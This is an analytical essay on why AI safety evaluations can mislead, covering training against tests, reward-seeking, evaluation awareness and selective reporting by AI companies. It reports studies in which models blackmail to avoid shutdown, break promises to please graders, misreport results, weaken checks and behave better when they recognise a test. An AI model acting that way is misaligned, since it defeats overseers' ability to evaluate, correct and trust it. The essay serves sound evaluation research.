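The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar criticism of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in 2025. Anthropic had run the same safety tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. The blogger suspected that Anthropic kept going until the model passed enough tests. If so, any model Anthropic released would pass, and passing would be little evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere.

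Only 5% of unsafe models pass the strict test described earlier. If a company tests ten unsafe versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A reader who initially put the risk of an unsafe model at 20% should then put it at about 9% after a pass, rather than the 1% that would apply if the company had tested only one version. Versions from one training run share many of their faults, so the real effect is probably smaller.

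Several of the card's authors replied in the same discussion that Anthropic hadn't trained very hard against its alignment assessment, and that its testers kept changing their methods instead of repeating a fixed set. One said the company had taken into account which tests it had already used to guide training, but acknowledged that there was no strict separation between tests for training and tests for measurement. Another conceded that changing the methods doesn't remove the problem. A company could still keep training and selecting models until its best testers stopped finding bad behaviour, even if the model could still produce it.

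Testing many snapshots also gives testers more chances to catch a deceptive model than a single test of the finished model does, an advantage the selection argument leaves out. One author thought that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point during its development. Testers gain this advantage only if they treat a slip as evidence about later versions too.

### Training on tasks that resemble the test

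A company can raise its score on a test without training on the test's own questions. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, and when they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain is weak evidence about rankings on the Arena itself. The experiment is still a clear example of training that helped much more with one kind of test than with others.

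Refusal training raises the same issue for safety. Benchmarks of harmful prompts such as HarmBench are public, and a model trained on them, or on close variants, will get better at refusing them. The model may have learned what makes a request harmful, or it may only have learned to recognise certain topics and phrases (the causal form of Goodhart's law). Or it may refuse more requests of every kind (the extremal form), which would fit the finding that models with high HarmBench scores tend to refuse more harmless requests. One of the Claude 4 card's authors accepted that nostalgebraist's description was accurate for some "pretty mundane" behaviours, and gave refusal training as the example.

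None of this has to be dishonest. Public harmful prompts are useful training material because they resemble what some users will ask. A company could also choose training data to raise a published score, but readers can't tell from the score alone why the company chose the data.

### Held-out tests

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether training made the models better or just taught them to game the benchmarks, since either would raise the score. A reader would need to know what the company trained on and which tests guided the training, but Cotra finds that public documents generally don't describe these practices in enough detail.

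On the other hand, companies fix known failures by training against them. If a test shows that a model blackmails people, the company should correct this, and the model's test score should improve as a result. A rule against training on test findings would lead companies to release models with known faults.

A held-out test, whose results the company doesn't use to guide training or to choose between versions of the model, can distinguish between the two explanations. The model should improve on the held-out test if training fixed the underlying problem, but not if the model only learned the familiar test.

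*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at Anthropic. The company had found that in fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the safety training at that point consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent would use. Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three such tests.

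They first trained on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%, so the problem was almost solved as far as these tests could show.

Training on another dataset produced equally good test scores with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In this dataset, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, but never faced one itself and had no tools. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour on such audits. The two kinds of training therefore produced models with similar test scores that behaved differently on the held-out audit.

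The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public model. Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They still think it makes sense for narrow problems, such as a single known jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything the company wants to fix.

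What a held-out test can show depends on how much it differs from the training material. New prompts from the same source can reveal that a model memorised answers or was selected because it scored well by chance. They won't reveal that a model has learned to behave well only in stories about being shut down, because they contain the same kind of story. To detect that, testers need different situations that involve the same property, as in Anthropic's audit.

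Held-out tests also become less informative as they are used. If a test finds a problem and the company retrains the model in response, the result has guided the training. nostalgebraist suggested using some tests much less often than others, and ideally only once, after all other work on the model is finished. OpenAI goes part of the way by taking half its jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that it doesn't use for training data. This keeps those prompts out of the training data, but the company could still choose between versions of the model by their scores.

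### Models that side with their grader

A model that has learned to give its testers what they want may do well even on an unfamiliar test. Such a model could result from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do the tasks as intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, observers can't tell which of these the model has learned by watching what it does.

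*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that does what the grader rewards from one that does what its developer wants. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One set taught that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other taught the reverse. The researchers used training documents because a model that reads such a claim in a prompt may disbelieve it or suspect a test.

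Both copies then took a coding test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs that tool to finish the job. The researchers did this with an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
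|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it had seen any of the documents. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

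Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

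The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, lists reasons for caution. The growth over training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked on that model. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that released models receive. The results are good evidence that this kind of training can make a model side with its grader, but they don't establish how strongly any public model does so.

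Reward-seeking matters less for most capability evaluations than for propensity evaluations. To please the grader of a hacking test, a model has to hack well, so its score still reflects what it can do. In a propensity evaluation, the testers usually want the model to be honest and to stay within its instructions. A reward-seeker can easily guess this, just as a capable model can guess the right answers to an ethics test, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it values honesty. A new scenario doesn't help if the model can still guess what the grader wants.

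Reward-seeking overlaps with evaluation awareness but differs from it. A model can recognise a test and ignore what the grader wants, and a reward-seeker may behave well in ordinary use because it believes someone is grading it there too. It becomes dangerous if it concludes that nobody is grading it or that the grader can't see what it is doing. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as their capabilities training went on, including during alignment evaluations.

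Safety training may not remove reward-seeking. If a company penalises a reward-seeking model for lying, the model may only learn that this grader penalises lies. Højmark and colleagues therefore want companies to check for reward-seeking throughout training. Outsiders can't do this alone, because they would need snapshots of the model from during training, which companies don't release. OpenAI staff did most of the fine-tuning in this study.

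## Models that recognise they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. A reward-seeking model behaves well wherever it expects a grader, and it has good reason to expect one in a safety test. Awareness causes the most trouble in propensity evaluations, where a model that would misbehave in real use can pass by recognising the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of these evaluations. It doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, and sometimes makes it worse.

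### How researchers detect awareness

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to count how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, Apollo Research, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py".

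*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes work by Neo Research, a Singapore lab that tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI using fictional scenarios in which someone threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness that they were being tested to nearly the level of American models.

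Counts of how often a model says it is being tested depend on how it words its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in spring 2026 the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them, and saw no large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Such counts also miss any case in which a model recognises a test but writes nothing about it.

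Testers can instead ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic included a measure of such "elicited" awareness based on transcripts from its own internal use. Testers need real transcripts for comparison. If a model labels 90% of tests as tests but also labels 85% of real sessions as tests, it can hardly tell them apart. Asking may also make the model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't have, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so while working on a task.

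The remaining method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) combines a probe with steering, in which researchers alter that activity to make the model more or less aware of a test and then observe its behaviour. Anthropic used both kinds of method on Mythos Preview and found internal signs of awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

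Internal readouts can detect awareness of testing that the model never states. They can also respond to features that often accompany tests, such as an unusually tidy or far-fetched story. Steering helps distinguish the two, because if researchers change the activity being measured and the model's behaviour stays the same, that activity probably had little effect on the behaviour.

Rates from different methods aren't comparable. Neo Research gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of nearly 80%, far above any figure in this section for Anthropic's newer models, but it used different scenarios and counted differently.

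### What Anthropic's 43% counts

Anthropic reported in its November 2026 system card that evaluation awareness had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Claude Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), examines where these figures come from and what they omit.

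An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A 1 means there is no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence of awareness is weak, or that the model was aware but nothing connects this to its actions. A score of 6 or higher requires readouts that connect awareness to something specific the model did. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher.

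The percentage therefore leaves out any transcript in which the model recognised the test and continued anyway, so the share of transcripts showing some awareness could be much higher. cheema finds it "surprisingly unclear" how common this awareness is, and attributes this to confusing wording and incomplete results.

The more serious criticism, made by cheema, is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% could include cases where the model refused to cover up a fraud that it would otherwise have covered up, as well as cases where it did something reckless because it thought nobody real would get hurt.

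Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, and the model's awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 430 of the 1,000. If all 20 cases are among the other 570, the rate without that influence is 3.5%, and the overall rate of 2% is too low. If all 20 are among the 430, the rate without that influence is zero, and 2% is too high.

The error could be much larger if the model mainly recognises the most tempting scenarios. For example, it might have misbehaved in half of those 430 cases had it thought they were real. If all 20 observed instances of misbehaviour are among the other 570, the true figure would then be 235 in 1,000, or 23.5%. Sorting the existing transcripts by awareness wouldn't reveal this, so Anthropic would have to rerun the same scenarios with the model less aware of the test.

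A deceptive model could pass safety tests without recognising all of them if it behaved well whenever it was in doubt, and misbehaved only when it was confident that it was in real use. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses this ability to recognise real use as "deployment awareness", which nobody has yet measured rigorously. A model that misbehaved whenever it failed to recognise a test would be easier to catch. If it recognised each test independently with a probability of 43%, it would recognise all of ten tests only about 0.02% of the time, and would probably give itself away in one that it missed.

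Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, rather than trying to stop it from noticing tests. The request is in the company's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. Cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance. If a model had it fully, awareness of testing would not affect the results, however common it was. The 43% figure suggests that Mythos 5.2 does not have it fully, because the figure includes only transcripts in which awareness affected what the model did.

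cheema gives Anthropic credit for a serious effort to measure awareness and for acknowledging that it affects the company's confidence in the model's safety. In its August risk report, Anthropic had already listed among its limitations that awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

### An outside experiment on Fable 5.2

Outsiders can study part of the missing effect themselves, because Fable 5.2 is again the public version of the same model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published two days after Fable's release, reports a small experiment on how often the model cheats.

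The task was a honeypot, meaning it contained a tempting shortcut the model wasn't supposed to take. In half of the comparison, peralice added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated with the ordinary prompt | Cheated with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

About 30 runs with each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one for Fable 5.2, whereas a drop from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 runs with each prompt. The result for Fable 5.1 is therefore compatible with a small effect or none. In peralice's view, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model that cheats less when told about the test.

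The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative". Because such measurements are expensive, the comparison covers one honeypot and one added line, which peralice chose because it had been the most telling change in an earlier experiment. The honeypot was very obvious and unlike a model's usual tasks. The original title described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid", but after a reader's comment peralice was no longer sure this was true and changed the title.

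On an unfinished benchmark of similar honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and almost never in most environments. Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated about 30% of the time. peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem and that the remaining cases were grading errors. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had been claiming its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences were large enough to matter to what the solutions did.

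The model also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had an exploitable flaw. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The benchmark makes the newer model look about three times as honest, but if peralice is right, much of that difference may come from how the model handles recognisable honeypots.

A model's ability to recognise tests can skew the safety comparisons that companies usually publish. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests. The newer model can score better simply because it is better at recognising the tests.

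### Agents that do worse in tests

Evidence from OpenAI points the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety evaluations with their behaviour in production (real use). They studied how agents on long tasks respond to something potentially important for safety, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. An agent succeeds if it handles this properly.

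To make the comparison fair, the study uses production decisions that test a similar distinction to the one in the evaluation. It defines the gap as the difference between a model's performance in the two settings. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in production, some substantially. If awareness of being tested simply made models behave better, their success rates should have been higher in the evaluations.

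Hsu and Arnesen then looked at what the models said the evaluations were for. The models that most often got this wrong had the largest gaps. For example, an agent that meets a locked file might conclude that the testers want to see whether it can get round the lock, when they want to see whether it stops and asks. In real use, the same agent might have no reason to treat the lock as a puzzle.

Harder evaluations could produce both more confusion and more failures, so that correlation alone wouldn't show that mistaken beliefs cause the gap. The researchers therefore also changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference to success rates. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

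The experiment is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective affects its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that this accounts for the whole gap between evaluation and production, and Hsu and Arnesen say only that it may explain the gap. Testers usually design evaluations to be difficult, and a production decision that looks comparable may still be easier. Outsiders can't check how well the two match without OpenAI's records of real use. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small effect.

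These results don't necessarily conflict with peralice's. The line that peralice added mentions a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", which is a strong hint about what the testers want. Fable 5.2 may have responded more to that hint than to being told it was in a test. Running the same honeypot with a line that mentions only a test would help settle this.

### When awareness helps and when it hurts

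Earlier experiments had suggested that models look safer when they recognise they are being tested. According to Hobbhahn, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. A company that observed little covert behaviour in an ordinary test would therefore have been too optimistic about how its model behaves outside tests.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since found a less consistent pattern in Gemini. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts that the model often recognised that a scenario was artificial, but this didn't reliably improve its behaviour. When it took the scenario for a puzzle or a capability challenge, it acted unethically more often. In one case, it reasoned that the solution was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle", a character in the story.

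*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* raises the possibility that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks the request has no real consequences. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a description of the same research, adds that the effect of awareness of being tested on safety differs between models. Companies and readers therefore cannot apply one standard correction to every score.

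Capability scores can also be too high or too low. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers, which would have raised its score. Models have also deliberately underperformed on some tasks, as Brazilek and Ornament note, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the capability being tested.

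Because tests may make a model look worse than it is, companies could excuse bad results by saying that the model misbehaved only because it thought it was playing a game. Sometimes this will be true, but the claim needs evidence, such as a better result when the testers make the purpose clear. Even then, the bad result still matters, because a model that mistakes a real computer system for an exercise could cause harm.

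### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, in which a new model continues real conversations from which the company has removed identifying details. OpenAI has also proposed using public chat data so that governments and independent researchers can run similar tests without access to private conversations. Evaluators can also write artificial scenarios that look real. Igor Ivanov, who designed a set of such tests called LURE, reports that he made them indistinguishable from production data.

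Researchers can also study real work, where there is no test for the model to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents partly for this reason. In a public collection of sessions, about 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission, and about 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating what it had achieved. In sessions from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

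This works for misbehaviour that happens every few hundred sessions. It is much less useful for catastrophic risks, because real users rarely give an agent a chance to sabotage its developer or help with a biological attack. Testers have to construct those situations to study them before release, and the more unusual a situation is, the more evidence a model has that it is being tested. OpenAI reduces this problem by building evaluations from failures it has seen in real use, and found that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. But such evaluations can't include a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

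Realistic tests may also become less convincing as models learn more about testing methods. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that companies filter details of particular evaluations, training environments and oversight methods out of their models' training data. Cam admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and wants experiments before anyone formally recommends filtering. Filtering would make it harder for a model to recognise a specific test, but a capable model might still notice that an email is implausible or that a company's files are too neat.

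Brazilek and Ornament suggest instead making real use look more like a test, so that a deceptive model could never be confident that nobody was checking. Ivanov likewise considers some suspicion in real use acceptable if it means that models can't tell tests from real use. But the OpenAI results suggest that a model which suspects a test in real use may guess the wrong purpose and behave worse than if it had taken the task at face value.

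### Measuring the effect directly

Even a very realistic test won't eliminate a model's awareness that it is being tested, so testers also need to know how much that awareness changes the result. They can run the same scenario several times and change only whether the model believes it is in a test. To do this, they can add a line to the prompt that mentions a test or names its purpose, or use steering to make the model more or less aware without changing the prompt. The difference in misbehaviour between runs shows the effect of awareness, which cheema found missing from Anthropic's card.

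A small difference in behaviour isn't always reassuring, because the model may not believe what the prompt tells it, or steering may have reduced its stated awareness of the test without removing its unstated awareness. Steering can also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so a rise in misbehaviour might be partly due to confusion. Comparing several methods would help, since they are unlikely to fail in the same way.

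Comparisons with production avoid these problems, and OpenAI has started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. But these comparisons require real decisions that match the test, which are hardest to find for rare and severe harms. They also require private records of real use, and steering requires access to the model's internals. Changing a line in the prompt requires neither, so peralice could publish results two days after the model's release.

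## What companies report and what they leave out

Outsiders learn the result of a safety test only if the company publishes it. The company decides which tests to run, which results go into the evaluation report and how fully to explain them. The selection can be misleading even if every number in the report is true.

### Three passes out of how many tests

Suppose safe models pass each of a company's tests 95% of the time, unsafe ones pass 50% of the time, and the tests err independently. If the company names three tests in advance and its model passes all three, then

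likelihood ratio = (0.95 ÷ 0.50)³ ≈ 6.9

A reader who started with a 20% chance that the model is unsafe should lower it to 3.5%.

Now suppose the company runs ten tests and publishes three that the model passed. A safe model will almost always have three passes to show. An unsafe one will too, unless it passes two or fewer of the ten, which has a probability of (1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 2^10, or about 5.5%. Therefore

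likelihood ratio ≈ 1 ÷ 0.945 ≈ 1.06

The reader's estimate should now fall only from 20% to 19%, although the published results look exactly the same.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The company named three tests in advance, and the model passed all three | 6.9 | 3.5% |
| The company ran ten tests and picked three passes | 1.06 | 19% |
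| The company published three passes, and either of the above is equally likely | 1.7 | 13% |
| The company published all ten results, with nine passes and one failure | 32 | 0.8% |
| The company published all ten results, with eight passes and two failures | 1.7 | 13% |

An honest company that reports three passes loses most of the credit for them if readers think it may have picked them from a larger set of results. It can avoid this by announcing its tests before running them. A full list of results with one failure is much better evidence of safety than three passes with no explanation of how they were chosen, so a reader who prefers the report without failures is making a mistake.

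Selection does this much damage only when the tests disagree. If every model either passed all ten tests or failed all ten, the ratio would be 1.9 whether the company reported all of them or picked three. But Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models very differently, so a company looking for flattering results would have plenty of tests to choose from, and it could also choose a lenient scorer.

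Published results can be skewed without anyone intending it. Most tests have flaws, and a team that gets an alarming result has more reason to look for them than a team that gets a reassuring one. If teams drop the tests in which they find serious flaws, the remaining results will look too good. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both explained why they were retiring certain biology tests, so readers can judge their reasons.

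### Whether silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller may be unable to hide bad news by saying nothing. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its own product's quality and can prove it at no cost. If nobody disclosed, buyers would expect 50, so every seller above 50 would gain by disclosing. Buyers would then expect only 25 from the sellers that stayed silent, so those above 25 would disclose too. This continues until every seller except the worst has something to gain from disclosing.

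Several of the argument's assumptions don't hold for AI. If they did, readers would treat a missing safety result as a failure, and companies would publish every result better than a failure without a law requiring it.

One is that buyers know the seller has the information. Suppose instead that they think there is a 50% chance that a seller never measured its product's quality. The process then stops at about 41. The silent sellers are those that never measured, which have an average quality of 50, and those that measured a quality below 41, which average about 21. Buyers expect about 41 from this group, so a seller with a quality of 30 does better by staying silent. In the same way, an AI company that stays silent about a bad result looks the same as one that never ran the test. Companies often have good reasons not to run a test, as when Anthropic skipped AI research tests that its recent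 models had already mastered.

Publishing details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and describing how testers got a model to perform at its best could help a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Readers therefore can't assume that whatever a company withholds is bad news.

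The most important difference is that the argument is about buyers, who suffer if the product is poor. Most of an AI company's customers want a model that does their work well. If the model helps someone make a weapon, the victims will mostly be people who never bought anything from the company and can't punish it for disclosing nothing.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* and found that developers give low priority to disclosing matters such as data sources and content moderators' working conditions unless disclosure helps product adoption or the law requires it.

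Companies seem to disclose more when their buyers ask questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and scored about five times as many points on average for disclosing how they build their models. Only four companies in the index sell mainly to businesses, so one unusually open company could account for much of the difference.

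Laws can replace some of the missing pressure from buyers. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Sharing frameworks this way may help regulators without informing the public.

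### The STREAM checklist

Even when a company reports a test, it can leave out what readers need to interpret the score. Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues drew up a checklist of these details for chemical and biological benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), in consultation with experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a particular threat
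- how its makers built and graded it
- how the testers elicited the model's ability
- how the model performed, including margins of error
- how people or other models performed
- how the company interpreted the results

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so the total for comparing reports is 23.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025. For most tests, two researchers judged each criterion independently, then discussed with the third researcher where their judgments differed. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment.

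Together, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight, if each criterion is judged by the best example in any of the reports. No single test came close to 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues found the same for safety frameworks, where a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

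None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues single out three of these as the most notable:

| Missing from all three reports | Why a reader needs it | Possible reason for leaving it out | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example question with a sample answer | To judge how hard the test is and whether it has much to do with the threat | The question may be dangerous, or may end up in training data | Publish one question with the sensitive parts blacked out |
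| Full details of elicitation | To judge whether the model could have done better | The details may help attackers or competitors | Show them to an outside body that can vouch for them |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | To know whether the test could have counted against the model | The company weighs many kinds of evidence together | Publish a set of warning signs in advance, without making it binding |

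Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning, or whether a broad summary was enough to score well, though a single example would have made much of this clear.

Under STREAM, a company can withhold dangerous details for security reasons and still meet the relevant criterion if an outside body confirms that the withheld material is in order. This weakens the argument that security makes thorough reporting impossible.

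A company could meet all the criteria for a bad test, such as one that has little to do with weapons, though readers would have a better chance of noticing. Reed and colleagues chose their companies because they reported in unusual detail. Some other companies hadn't published a report for their best model, or had published too little on chemistry and biology to be worth comparing.

### Whether the 2026 reports do better

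Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison for the 2026 reports. The reports Anthropic and OpenAI published in September are clearly more informative about some things, such as the thresholds they set for biology tests and, in Anthropic's case, the model versions and margins of error.

Progress on the missing criteria is slower. The marks meet STREAM's criteria only in part, because neither company says what combination of results would change its decision. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and these two reports fit that trend. But they come from two of the most open companies, so they show little about the rest of the industry.

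*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger collection of about 102,000 public results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' versions gave none of these details, and the outsiders' versions gave them only 16.6% of the time.

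Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so most published scores have no second measurement to check them against. When several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

The collection covers all kinds of benchmarks and many obscure models, so these figures don't describe the biology chapter of a long system card. Much of the data also comes from a community repository, which may lack details given in the original documents. The figures are better evidence of how easily readers can compare public scores than of how carefully testers worked.

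### Late, short and missing reports

Some reports come out too late to inform the public when a model is released. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and later published a short card for the preview version, but the report that Reed and colleagues assessed didn't come out until June 27. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one the following month. Other models never get a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model wasn't a frontier model.

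OpenAI's reason may have been sound, since a model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to add much risk. But if a company decides which models need a report, readers have to trust the company's judgement, which the report was supposed to let them check. A late report is better than none because it can still correct false impressions and inform later decisions, but it can't help anyone decide whether to use or object to a model in the weeks after release.

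Less evidence is available about Chinese developers, and it suggests that they publish less. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. In the transparency index, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41 for all 13 companies. Two American companies, xAI and Midjourney, scored lower, at 14 each.

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. A missing evaluation report matters less for these models in one way, because outsiders can download them and run many of the missing tests themselves, as Neo Research did with DeepSeek's models. But testing before release matters more, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer can't recall the model once someone finds a dangerous capability.

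The index scores companies on 100 indicators, many of which have little to do with safety tests, such as what data they used and how large the model is. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was 17 points lower than a year earlier and only 4 points higher than in the first edition in 2023. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report for the index, down from 74% a year earlier.

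Part of the fall may come from changes to the index's indicators, several of which the researchers made stricter in 2025. The lower participation doesn't have this problem, but a company can decline to prepare a report for the index and still publish a lot. Anthropic didn't prepare one in 2025, yet it came second among the six companies that have been in all three editions. OpenAI came last of the six, even though its system cards are among the most detailed on dangerous capabilities. A company's openness about its training data seems to be a poor guide to its openness about biological weapons.

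Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found a similar split between topics in reporting on social impacts. They compared 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, across seven areas, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers who label data. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

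Outsiders can't fill every gap, though. They can test a public model for bias, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, how much energy training used and how it treated its workers. Outsiders also can't fully assess catastrophic risks, because they rarely have access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests or to records of how staff use the model.

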